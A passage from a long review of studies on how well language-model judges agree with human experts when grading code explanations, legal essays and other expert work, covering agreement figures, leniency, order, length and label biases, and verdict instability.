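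GPT-4o reached a correlation of 0.75 on these summaries, three times its correlation in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*. The most likely reason is that the summaries ranged from useless to excellent, since Shang and colleagues collected them from eight generators, from small specialised models to GPT-4o itself. Such a set is much easier to rank than 150 summaries that differ mainly in how much detail they include. The experts also had a scoring guide describing what to look for in a summary, including how to treat wordiness, and the model judges received the same dimensions and criteria.

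The figures slightly overstate how well the judges did, because they come from the prompt and settings that suited each judge best on these same outputs. The experts also discussed the outputs on which their grades differed most before settling on a final grade, which probably removed some noise and helped the judges. But the judges were at a disadvantage because they saw only the decompiled version, while the experts could look at the original source code.

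The choice of judge affected agreement with the experts more than the prompt did. Most of the largest models agreed with the experts slightly more when the prompt included one worked example for each grade, and agreed less when it asked for step-by-step reasoning. The two weakest judges did best with step-by-step reasoning.

For 149 of the 1,233 outputs, the judges' average grade differed from the experts' grade by at least two points. Only 18 of these were summaries, compared with 70 names and 61 pieces of rewritten code. The researchers examined 100 such cases. The most common cause, in 34 of them, was code with no text or familiar function calls to indicate its purpose.

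The judges were also considerably more generous than the experts, despite good rank correlations. When the experts gave an output 1 or 2, about 47% of the judges' scores were above 3.

### Comments in other human languages

*Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (Katzy, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the newest judges in this group of studies, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 Coder Next. Five small code models wrote comments in English, Dutch, Polish, Greek and Chinese. Human annotators labelled 12,500 of these comments as correct, partly correct or incorrect, and recorded which of 26 types of error each contained. The judges saw the surrounding code and the developer's original comment.

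The best judges' agreement with the annotators was 0.6 to 0.8 on quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalizes small disagreements only lightly. In Chinese, no judge reached 0.3.

Agreement in English was also lower than Katzy and colleagues had expected, because the judges were too strict. They tended to call partly correct comments incorrect, and people often accepted comments that a judge had rejected. When a judge called an English comment correct, the annotators almost always considered it at least partly correct. In the other languages, the judges were too lenient and more likely to approve comments that people had rejected. A researcher who compared the languages by these grades would therefore underestimate how much better the English comments were.

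The judges were much worse at identifying what was wrong with a comment. For many types of error, the annotators found the error in hardly any of the comments the judges had flagged for it. The judges too often flagged comments for lacking detail or leaving out an identifier. They were reliable mainly on obvious errors, such as a web address or runnable code inside the comment.

Some judges often failed to give a usable answer. One small model, gpt-oss-20b, produced output that a script couldn't read for more than 20% of the prompts. With step-by-step prompts, a much larger Qwen model returned a correctly formatted but empty answer for over 60% of the Polish comments and over 80% of the Dutch ones. A script that treated an empty list of errors as "no errors" would have passed all of these comments, so any agreement figure should be reported with the number of missing verdicts.

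### Agreeing on a grade for different reasons

Two raters can also give the same grade for different reasons. In *Beyond Agreement* (Cotoranu, 2026), two cybersecurity experts and two model judges graded 71 short technical explanations with a shared rubric and justified each grade. The experts' justifications differed more in meaning than the models' did, even when the experts gave the same grade.

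The greater variety in the experts' justifications could mean that they drew on different experience, or just that the models write in a more uniform style. Either way, agreement between two model judges is weaker evidence than agreement between two experts who reach the same grade for different reasons. With only two raters of each kind, the result is too limited to support a general conclusion about people and models, but it is a reason to read the justifications.

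*Semantic Similarity of LLM Explanations in Software Engineering Tasks* (Andersson and Wang, 2026), a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology, adds a comparison of whole explanations. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 240 explanations of Python code and of the classification of software requirements. Survey participants and a model judge then compared selected pairs on six aspects of quality. The participants and the judge did not always agree, and no generator was better than the others on every aspect. The thesis describes this comparison as exploratory because it covers only a small selection of the explanations.

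### The figures side by side

Because the studies use different measures, the rows below are not directly comparable with one another.

| Study | Text and criterion | Judge | Items and raters | Agreement among people | Agreement of judge with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* | Code summaries: content adequacy | GPT-4-turbo | 1,163; nine people, three per item | Alpha 0.81 (Java), 0.69 (Python) | Alpha 0.58, 0.63 |
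| Same study | Conciseness | GPT-4-turbo | Same | Alpha 0.58, 0.57 | Alpha 0.40, 0.36 |
| Same study | Fluency and understandability | GPT-4-turbo | Same | Alpha 0.62, 0.56 | Alpha 0.29, 0.44 |
| *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* | Code summaries: overall grade | GPT-4o | 150; two people | Rho 0.74 | Rho 0.25 |
| Koutcheme and colleagues | Feedback on Dart: every fault, at least one, none invented | GPT-4 | 150; one teacher | – | Kappa 0.48, 0.22, 0.40 |
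| Porbeck and colleagues | Failure explanations: problem, clarity, action, brevity | Average of three judges | 24; twelve people | All twelve agreed on 10, 4, 9 and 0 items | Raw agreement 86%, 74%, 88%, 58%; kappa at most 0.16 |
| Lekshmi-Narayanan and colleagues | Student explanations: correct or not | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1,854, of which 60 incorrect | – | Raw agreement 96%; kappa about 0.28 |
| Shang and colleagues | Function names | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 411; three experts | Alpha 0.80 | Rho 0.79 |
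| Same study | Summaries of decompiled code | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 411; three experts | Alpha 0.71 | Rho 0.77 |
| Same study | Rewritten decompiled code | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 411; three experts | Alpha 0.66 | Rho 0.70 |
| Katzy and colleagues | Code comments in five human languages | Best of eight judges | Drawn from 12,500 labelled comments | – | Weighted kappa 0.6 to 0.8; below 0.3 in Chinese |
| Hadhoud and colleagues | Contest editorials: correct or not | Gemini 3 Pro, with a reference | 22; one medallist | – | Kappa 0.61 |

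### Criteria, tasks and newer models

People and model judges both agree more on what a text covers than on how well it reads. Brevity is particularly hard to agree on. The twelve raters in the failure study were never unanimous on it, so model judges match human ratings poorly partly because there is no settled answer to match. A researcher who needs a grade for brevity would do better to set a word limit and count the words.

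False statements matter most in a bug diagnosis, but there is less evidence on how well model judges catch them. In the two most direct tests, GPT-4 missed about half of the 72 Dart feedback responses that invented a fault, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, with its best-balanced prompt, missed about three-quarters of the 60 incorrect student explanations. If the items were independent, the plausible range for GPT-4's miss rate would be about 38% to 62%. The real uncertainty is greater because the items aren't independent: the feedback covers only 15 exercises and the student explanations only four programs.

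The same caution applies to the other studies. The 24 failure explanations cover eight bugs, and the 150 summaries on which GPT-4o did poorly as a judge describe 50 pieces of code. Twelve raters give a more reliable grade for each explanation than two, but they don't show how the judge would do on other bugs.

Newer and older models can be compared fairly only within the same study. GPT-4-turbo's alpha on content adequacy was more than three times that of GPT-3.5-Turbo. The later step from GPT-4o to DeepSeek-V3.2 raised the rank correlation only from 0.75 to 0.77 on summaries of decompiled code, but from 0.58 to 0.70 on rewritten code. A plausible explanation is that, on summaries, judges were already close to the limit set by the experts' own disagreements, but they still had room to improve where they had to follow a program's logic.

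If so, the models of late 2026 should be better at catching false claims about code than any judge in the table, since they are far better programmers. They may improve much less at judging matters of taste. The newest judges tested here came out between late 2025 and early 2026, and several were the smaller, cheaper models in their families.

#### Languages with few experts

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Java, Python and decompiled C. The only study of explanations of code in a less common programming language is the one on Dart, which had 150 items and one teacher. None of the studies covers Perl or Swift. The five languages in the study of code comments are human languages.

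The gap results largely from how agreement is measured. Researchers need experts to compare the model with, so they choose languages that the available experts know. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* restricted its material to Java, Python, C and C++ because those were the languages its two evaluators knew. Researchers therefore know least about how well a model judge works in languages where experts are scarce, which is where they need one most. An alpha of 0.6 on Java summaries is weak evidence of how well a judge would rate diagnoses of Perl programs, because the task is different and so is the amount of the language the judge has seen.

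## How far model judges agree with experts in other fields

Researchers in nutrition, law and science are also short of qualified raters, and several have compared model judges with the few experts they could hire. Their studies cover more kinds of question than the studies of code do, which makes it easier to see why agreement is close in some cases and poor in others, but they don't test a judge's knowledge of Swift.

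### Dietitians and psychologists

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) reported an early comparison of a model judge with human experts. They wrote 25 prompts about diet and 25 about mental health, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo answered each one. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer to each prompt in their own field, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs of answers.

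GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%, where chance would give 50%. The dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time, and the psychologists 72%. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert in the field raised its agreement to 68% and 64%, but with 25 prompts per field, each four-point gain amounts to about one prompt. The instruction didn't consistently help on narrower questions either. It lowered agreement about which mental-health answer was clearer from 70% to 40%, although each figure covers only about ten prompts.

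The written reasons help explain the gap. The experts rejected answers that gave outdated or harmful advice, such as one that suggested a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often missed these faults and repeated details from the answers instead. It also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, much as GPT-4o did with code summaries.

People without training in either field agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time, so a researcher who checked GPT-4 against crowd workers would have trusted it more than one who checked it against experts. The same could easily happen with code, since ordinary programmers miss many false claims and a judge that missed the same ones would appear to agree with them.

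### Later comparisons with closer agreement

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) built *PRBench* to grade long answers to legal and financial questions. They had 182 professionals write 1,100 questions, each with 10 to 30 criteria. Each criterion is a single yes-or-no statement, such as "the answer discusses a particular section of US tax law". Some criteria describe faults, and an answer loses points for meeting them.

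The judge was chosen by having two experts and several models mark the criteria for answers to 101 of the questions. The two experts had a kappa of 0.59 with each other. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini each had average kappas of about 0.60 with the experts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.54. The experts had a slightly higher F1 than the best judge, 0.81 compared with 0.80. The two better judges were therefore about as good as a second expert, but not better.

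Agreement was higher in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* by Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026). Models proposed equations to fit scientific data, and judges answered three questions about them:

- whether an equation that a model wrote from memory matched the published one
- which items on a checklist of scientific requirements an equation satisfied
- how much of a hidden equation it recovered, on a five-level scale

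For the last two, the judge could run code, so it could test whether a formula ever gave a negative value for a quantity that can't be negative, instead of guessing from the formula's appearance.

Five researchers with scientific training graded a sample without seeing the judge's grades. Kappa between the judge and the researchers' majority grade was 0.77 for memory, 0.82 for the checklist and 0.84 for the hidden equation. The hidden equation figure is a quadratic-weighted kappa, and the exact grades matched only two-thirds of the time. All three fall within the range of kappas between pairs of researchers, though the checklist result is at the bottom of its range, 0.82 to 0.91.

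In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 a much broader question, which of two AI-written research reports was better. Fifty people with graduate degrees and a background in computing or AI judged the same ten pairs of reports, with five people per pair. GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. With so few pairs, GPT-5.5's true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

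### Poor results in law

Three legal studies are less encouraging. The largest gap between a model judge and experts was on an exam for members of the Polish body that settles disputes over public contracts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models write the exam's practice judgment and submitted the texts to the official committee. GPT-4o marked the same texts, using the official criteria and a correct analysis of the case.

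| Model that wrote the judgment | Use of the law, out of 30: committee | Use of the law: GPT-4o | Total out of 100: committee | Total: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 28 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 28 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 0 | 28 | 8 | 85 |

The committee would have failed all three texts, while GPT-4o would have passed them with high marks. GPT-4o also barely distinguished the worst text from the others. The committee and GPT-4o were much closer in their marks for language, so they disagreed about legal substance. The texts cited provisions that didn't exist or didn't apply, but they looked professional enough to impress even the committee at first. Three texts are too few to estimate an error rate, but a gap of at least 51 points on each is hard to attribute to chance.

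In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) tested model judges on a different task, assessing "rationales" for court decisions. These are extracts from human-rights cases, chosen by software or a lawyer to show why a court found a violation. A second lawyer decided whether each of 30 sets of extracts supported the court's finding and whether the set was sufficient to reach that finding. Three open-weight models from 2024 answered the same questions.

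Agreement (kappa) between the models and the lawyer ranged from −0.23 to 0.40, depending on the model, question and prompt. Only two of the 18 results were clearly above zero, and the models often disagreed about the same document. Many of the software's extracts were meaningless fragments, so the task didn't always require subtle judgment. A study with 30 documents and one lawyer can't show how much better a newer judge would do.

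#### A reading that every judge missed

The third legal study, *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, is the most informative about why model judges and experts disagree. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three examiners and 26 models grade the same 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam. All the graders had the official grading rules and a reference answer.

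On ten of the fifteen answers, the three examiners agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.75, and so did three leading models. The other five answered a question about when a company is bound by what its director does. Three of these reached the right conclusion without citing the deciding section of the law, an omission the grading rules don't cover. One examiner treated it as a very serious error and gave marks of 1 or 2 out of 10, while the other two gave 6 to 8. The examiners' alpha on this question was −0.34, which is worse than chance.

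The three leading models identified the missing section every time but still gave marks between 5.5 and 7. Of all 26 judges, 22 marked in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and three fell between that range and the strict examiner. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the strict examiner, and it did so inconsistently. More capable models were no closer to the strict examiner.

This evidence comes from only three answers to one question. But the strict examiner's reading of the rules was legitimate, and a researcher who relied on the models alone would not have learned of it.

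### What separates the good results from the bad

The age of the judge explains part of the difference. GPT-4, GPT-4o and the open-weight models of 2024 produced the worst results here, and later models mostly did better. But GPT-4.1 did better than the newer, smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on the legal and financial criteria, and some recent results are modest. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested how models plan experiments, a judge's scores for experimental design correlated with two experts' scores at 0.41 and 0.54. The experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.73, although the margins of error overlap.

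How specific each criterion is probably matters as much as dividing up the grade. The Polish exam had separate marks for eight qualities, so dividing up the grade isn't enough by itself. Its 30-point criterion was whether the text used the laws that exist, apply and are needed, so GPT-4o had to find every legal error itself. A criterion in *PRBench* names the fact to look for. The expert who wrote it had already done most of the legal analysis, and the judge only had to check whether the answer contained that fact.

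The better results are therefore less reassuring for a researcher without experts, because someone who can't find a Perl programmer to grade explanations will also struggle to find one to write 16 criteria for each bug. The scientific checklists are a more useful example to follow, because they drew on published papers and the judge could test many of the items by running code.

How far model judges agree with experts also depends on whether the experts agree on the standard. The Thai study is the best evidence for this because the judges, examiners and rules stayed the same throughout. The models agreed with each other almost as well on the contested question as on the others (alpha 0.68), while agreement among the examiners fell sharply. Agreement among several models is therefore a poor sign that a question has a settled answer.

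### Why matching a second expert can mean little

Researchers often say that a judge is good enough if it agrees with an expert as often as a second expert does. The less often experts agree with each other, the weaker this standard is. On the research reports, a second expert agreed with the first 58% of the time, while a judge choosing at random would have agreed 50% of the time.

A judge can agree with an expert more often than a second expert does, without knowing more than either of them. Suppose that, in every pair of reports, 70% of experts prefer one report and 30% prefer the other. Two randomly chosen experts agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, the same figure that Artiles and colleagues found. A judge that always picks the more popular report agrees with an individual expert 70% of the time, but it is wrong about every pair if the minority is right.

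Averaging the experts' grades has a similar effect. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts and two model judges rated emotional support from chatbots on three scales. The experts' kappa with each other was 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40. The judges' kappa with the experts' average was between 0.63 and 0.72, so the judges looked worse than a second expert on the first scale and much better on the third. The researchers warn against concluding that the judges outperformed the experts. Huang and colleagues also compared their judges with the majority of five people but compared the people with each other in pairs, which gave the judges an advantage.

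The result also depends on which experts a researcher hires. The two lenient Thai examiners had an alpha of 0.76 with each other, but alpha fell to 0.22 when the strict examiner replaced one of them. A model judge with an alpha of 0.5 would look poor compared with the first pair and excellent compared with the second.

Agreement rates can depend on what counts as agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, gives a median agreement of 83% between model judges and experts across 13 studies. One judge in the review agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

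Low agreement between experts can come from vague instructions rather than different views of the subject, in which case clearer definitions will help. *Thomson* (2026) cites an analysis of guidelines for human raters in language research, which found that 77% had at least one flaw, such as an ambiguous definition or an unclear scale. The measure of agreement can also exaggerate the problem. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), three experts had an alpha of only 0.34, even though at least two of them gave the same answer to 92% of the questions. But the 92% is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, since two of three people must agree whenever there are only two possible answers.

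A researcher should therefore read the items on which experts disagree before using their agreement as a target. If the experts were applying different rules, the researcher can choose one rule and have them grade again. If any of them made a factual mistake, the researcher should use the factually correct grade, even if most of the experts got it wrong.

### Applying these results to explanations of code

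Explanations of code are easier to judge than legal essays or dietary advice, because a compiler or a test can settle many of their claims. On narrow questions, such as whether Swift allows a `var` parameter, a recent model judge given the compiler's output should do about as well as model judges did on scientific equations, although nobody has tested this in Swift.

Whether an explanation gives enough detail is more like the contested Thai question, because two Perl experts could easily disagree about whether the repair study's vague advice on the `i` flag is enough. If the prompt doesn't specify how much detail is enough, most model judges may well interpret the standard the same way, and the researcher will see consistent grades with no sign of a problem.

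The repair study used the same judge as the study of dietary advice, and both relied on a single overall verdict. The judge's 64% agreement with dietitians is therefore a more relevant warning for the repair study than the figures from *PRBench*, though it doesn't show that the repair study's grades were wrong.

In the Polish exam, GPT-4o gave high marks to texts that cited nonexistent laws. A model judging explanations of code could likewise give high marks to one that recommends a nonexistent library function. To catch this, a simple script can look up every function name in the library's documentation before the judge sees the explanation.

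## Errors that model judges make, and how to spot them

Leniency is the most harmful fault in a judge of code explanations, because a fluent, plausible but wrong diagnosis passes and nothing in the results reveals it. In an extreme case, GPT-4o gave high marks to texts that cited nonexistent laws. Besides favoring their own output, judges react to labels, order and length, miss small changes that reverse a meaning, and change their verdicts when they judge the same text again.

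### Leniency

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, had GPT-3.5-Turbo write rationales for 18 sets of questions, from arithmetic to the sentiment of product reviews. They kept only the rationales that ended in the correct answer, since they wanted to train smaller models on them. To check quality, they drew 20 rationales from each set and had GPT-4o judge whether the reasoning helped to reach the answer. GPT-4o rated 359 of the 360 as helpful. A person then read the one it had rejected and found it helpful too.

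Zhu and colleagues treat this as confirmation that the rationales were good. Most of them probably were, because of the filter. But the paper reports no human check of the other 359, and GPT-4o's only rejection was a mistake, so there is no evidence that it could recognise a bad rationale. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that a judge that approves everything gives a score of 100% whatever the true rate.

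The share of explanations that a judge correctly rejects is the share that are bad multiplied by the judge's specificity. With no correct rejections in 360, that product is probably below about 1%. This result fits a specificity of 50% if 2% of the explanations are bad, and fits a specificity of 5% equally well if 20% are bad.

GPT-4o could also see that each rationale ended in the right answer. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight", ignoring faulty reasoning when the final result is correct, among the known biases of judges. A judge that sees a working repair could likewise overlook a false diagnosis, so it is safer to leave the generator's repaired program out of the judge's prompt.

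#### How common it is

Thakur and colleagues reported in 2024 that judges tended to mark an answer correct when in doubt. Later results are mostly consistent with this. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges that decide whether an AI agent has finished a task on a computer. Wrong approvals outnumbered wrong rejections three to one overall, and about two to one for the strongest judges. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60–65% of the errors made by the three best small judges were approvals of wrong answers.

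These ratios depend partly on how many wrong answers each set contains. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives separate figures for correct and wrong programs, which are easier to interpret. They show that two leading models of the same period had quite different faults. In C++, Python, Java and JavaScript, GPT-4o approved 84–90% of correct programs and 37–43% of wrong ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet approved 62–67% of correct programs and 15–27% of wrong ones.

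Some judges are too strict. In *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol decided whether coding agents had really moved a program to a new set of tools. It disagreed with human researchers on 16 of 156 cases, and in 14 of those it rejected work that they accepted. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites earlier work in which models graded essays more harshly than people did. Researchers have to measure which way a judge errs on their own task.

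Nobody has firmly established why judges are lenient, but part of the reason may be that good generators make errors that are hard to see. In *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had judges choose between a correct and a wrong answer to a coding problem, using 5,352 such pairs. Twelve judges averaged 79.5% accuracy when both programs came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 62.1% when both came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Gemini pairs may have involved harder problems. But if Gemini's errors were subtler, a judge comparing the two generators would miss more of them and overrate Gemini.

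#### Signs in one's own data

A pass rate near 100% is the obvious warning sign, and another is a pass rate that hardly changes between a good generator and a poor one. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) describes a measure that gave 100% under every condition compared, so it provided no information about the system. Tied scores are a similar sign. When Jiang and colleagues had ten judges score programs one at a time from 1 to 5, the correct and wrong programs in a pair got the same score about half the time.

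In *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026), Grynets and colleagues recommend scoring a system that does nothing and checking whether it beats the real one. They learned this while testing an agent that converts code from the Oracle database system to PostgreSQL. On an automatic measure of behaviour, an empty script matched the original exactly in 11 of 20 cases, because the original produced no output in those cases. The real agent matched exactly in only one.

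For explanations, the equivalent is a diagnosis with no content, such as "The program contains an error. Correct it so that it passes the tests." A diagnosis copied from a different problem also works. If the judge approves many of these, its other approvals are weak evidence that an explanation is good. Seeded errors are a harder test of the same ability.

#### What helps

An expert reference is the best-supported remedy, as the finance study by Krumdick and colleagues showed. Changing the prompt can also make a judge more or less strict, but this usually has a drawback. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (2026) tested judges that check database queries against a company's definitions. Its prompts allowed a judge to reject a query only if it gave a concrete counterexample. With the best version of the prompt, which also supplied the query's result, gpt-oss-20b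 wrongly rejected only 1 of 33 correct queries, but it caught only 68 of 104 wrong ones. A second judge, gemma-4-12b, still rejected 25 correct queries.

The rewritten prompt for the repair study also requires the judge to give proof for each statement it marks false, so the judge could miss errors in the same way. But the judge can also reject a bad rationale through the separate questions about the cause and the remedy, which require no proof.

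*Beyond Consensus* (2025) found that majority voting did not correct for judges that reliably accept good answers but miss bad ones. It proposes a minority veto, in which a few rejections are enough to fail an answer, though this still can't catch an error that every judge misses.

Repeated votes from the same model add especially little information. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reported correlations between repeated votes of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. If votes have correlation r, then n of them are worth about n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes. Five Qwen3 votes at 0.95 are worth about 1.04 independent votes, and five MiniMax votes at 0.68 are worth about 1.3. Using models from several companies should help more, although capable models still make many of the same mistakes.

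### Comments, labels and tone

Moon and colleagues also tested how easily irrelevant details in code sway a judge. They took 200 problems in each of five languages from a programming contest for beginners, with one correct and one wrong solution to each problem. They removed all comments, then made changes that didn't alter what the programs did. The table shows how each change affected GPT-4o's approval rates, in percentage points, across the four languages mentioned above.

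| Change to the program | Approval of correct programs | Approval of wrong programs |
|---|---|---|
| Comment saying that the code is correct | +5.3 to +7.8 | +9.4 to +12.3 |
| Comment suggesting an expert author | −0.1 to +4.1 | +0.8 to +4.3 |
| Comment suggesting a beginner | −6.4 to −4.2 | −7.9 to −4.0 |
| Variable names replaced by 24 random letters | −1.7 to +2.6 | +2.1 to +7.7 |
| Comments describing the wrong task | −26.7 to −22.4 | −19.4 to −15.2 |
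| A function that is never used | −7.0 to −2.9 | −4.1 to +4.5 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the stricter judge, but it was more easily misled. Adding a comment that the code was correct raised its approval of wrong programs by 15 to 19 points.

The largest effect came from comments that described the wrong task. GPT-4o apparently relied on the comments over the code, and rejected many correct programs. This is worrying for anyone grading explanations, because an explanation also describes code, and a judge that relies on the description too readily will approve a false one.

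Having the judge write test cases before it gave a verdict did not remove these effects. Deleting comments from the program is a simple precaution against the effects that comments cause. Jiang and colleagues advise against it because their judges were more accurate with comments, but the average difference was only about one percentage point (70.3% against 69.3%), and the researchers had not planted any misleading comments.

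*Bias in the Loop* tested labels in the prompt instead of comments in the code. It used the pairs from CodeJudgeBench and attached a short note to each program, for example that one was a refined revision and the other the original draft. The smallest judge, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, had to choose between two repairs of the same program. When the correct repair came first, it chose correctly 67% of the time without notes and 88% when the note called that repair refined. When the wrong repair came first and the note called it refined, accuracy fell from 49% to 20%.

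Telling the judge that one answer was confident and constructive and the other hesitant had an even larger effect. Its accuracy was 93% when the answer described as confident was correct and 13% when that answer was wrong. On one hard problem, the note raised the judge's probability for the correct choice from 0.01 to 0.71. This suggests that labels matter most when the judge is unsure, though a single example can't establish a general mechanism.

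Without notes, an OpenAI GPT model did much better, choosing the correct repair 83% of the time. The note about refinement raised this to 93%. The researchers tested this judge only with the favourable note on the correct repair, so they could not show how often the same note on a wrong repair would have misled it.

A model judge may be swayed by an explanation's claims about its own quality or by information about its source. To check for this, a researcher can add "This diagnosis is correct" to a sample of explanations and count the verdicts that change. As a precaution, the researcher can remove anything that reveals where an explanation came from, including the model's name, the round of repair and any earlier rating. A script can also delete sentences that praise the explanation.

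### Order

Swapping the order of the two programs in CodeJudgeBench changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to prefer the second program on every task. Qwen3-32B did better when the correct program came first if it was judging new code, but when it came second if it was judging repairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected.

Showing a model judge each pair of answers in both orders reveals whether it favors one position. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini chose whichever answer came first in both orders on 83 pairs and whichever came second on 16, a clear preference for the first position. Roughly equal numbers would have suggested that it was unsure about those pairs.

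Averaging the two orders is the usual remedy. It cancels a constant preference for one position, but it can hide a weakness that matters later. When Jiang and colleagues averaged both orders, AceReason-Nemotron-14B and Qwen3-14B were almost equally accurate at judging new code (72.9% and 72.4%). But when a judge had to prefer a correct program to every wrong one in a group, AceReason succeeded 30% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs and Qwen 37%. Jiang and colleagues attribute the gap to AceReason's stronger position bias. It is better to count a pair as a tie when the verdict changes with the order, as Zheng and colleagues did with GPT-4, and to report how many such pairs there were.

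Wong and colleagues avoided this fault by having GPT-4 grade each rationale separately. A researcher who puts ten explanations in one prompt to save money may reintroduce it.

### Length

Model judges tend to favour longer texts, and more strongly than people do. For example, GPT-4o gave high grades to needlessly detailed code summaries. One plausible reason is that a longer text contains more true statements, and a judge gives credit for these without subtracting enough for the rest.

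Length bias is weaker in better judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* added the same harmless padding to answers and measured a bias of 0.55 for the small Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for MiniMax's models. Telling a judge that an answer is long can have the opposite effect. In *Bias in the Loop*, a note that the correct answer was "extended, highly detailed" made the GPT judge less likely to choose it, and its accuracy on test cases fell from 77% to 62%. A test for length bias should therefore lengthen the answer itself, not just describe it as long.

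Researchers can detect a bias toward length in their own data by checking whether the judge gives higher grades to longer explanations among those that an expert graded equally. A correlation between length and grade is not enough evidence, since a longer explanation may be more complete. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* automates a similar comparison for code by extracting the criteria that people and models weigh differently.

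The simplest precaution is to give every generator the same word limit. The judge remains just as biased, but the explanations vary less in length, so the bias affects its scores less.

### Small changes that reverse the meaning

Model judges can miss a small change that makes a correct program wrong, and changing a single word can also make a correct explanation wrong. In tests on HumanEval-X, a version of HumanEval in several programming languages, large model judges were good at grading programs written by other models but failed to distinguish correct solutions from copies with one minimal change, even though GPT-4-turbo had seemed good at noticing planted bugs.

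A judge may miss a small error because it recognises the general approach and doesn't check every step. This is often enough to detect wrong programs written by models, since most differ from a correct solution in several places, but it can miss a Swift diagnosis whose only error is `let` in place of `var`.

The same tests also scored programs without a judge, using the combined probability that a language model assigned to the pieces of each program's text. This score consistently separated the correct solutions from the altered copies, but it was worse than the judges at grading model-written programs. The model may have partly memorized the original solutions, which have been public for years, so there is little reason to expect the same success with explanations of new bugs.

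Running the code is a more reliable way to catch a judge's errors than reading its justifications. If an explanation recommends a specific edit, a script or a person can make exactly that edit and run the tests. When that isn't possible, readers can look for a justification that would fit the opposite claim equally well, such as praise for "correctly identifying the boundary error" without specifying which boundary.

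### Verdicts that change between runs

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same item. Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, and at 0 the model should in theory always choose the most probable one. Yet Grynets and colleagues report that a judge deciding whether a database program's behaviour was intended or accidental changed 16.2% of its verdicts when rerun on the same items at temperature 0.

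If the judge's verdicts changed only on items where it was effectively tossing a coin, about 32% of the items must have been toss-ups, since two tosses differ half the time. If the judge leaned one way on the uncertain items, there must have been more of them.

Other recent figures are lower:

| Judge | Study | Temperature | Verdicts that differed between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) | 1 | 13.3% |
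| GPT-4o-mini | Same study | 0 | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Same study | 1 | 13.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Same study | 0 | 7.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) | 0 | 6.4% |
| Several leading models | *Jagged Judges* (2026) | 0 | 2–9% |

A judge's verdicts still vary somewhat between runs at temperature 0, probably because the provider's computers process requests in changing batches and round numbers slightly differently each time. This matters only when two verdicts are almost equally probable. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 40 of 50 items, and nearly a third of its verdicts differed between runs on the other ten. The overall winner between the two models it compared never changed. Unstable verdicts are therefore a greater problem for grading individual explanations than for finding out which of two clearly different generators is better.

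Grading every item twice reveals the unstable ones, and taking the majority of three runs makes the grades steadier. If a judge is right about an item 80% of the time, using the majority of three runs reduces its error rate on that item from 20% to about 10%. When the judge is equally likely to be right or wrong, extra runs don't help, so an expert should grade those items.

A judge that always gives the same verdict can still be wrong. In *Bias in the Loop*, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B gave the same verdict on two repairs in 66% of repeated cases without notes, and in 87% when a note called one repair confident, because it was following the note. A judge that is stable on identical prompts may also change its answer when the prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. The judge in *JEV-as-a-Judge* never changed its answer in 96 repeated requests, but did so in four of 48 when the researchers reworded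 the criteria.

### What has improved with newer judges

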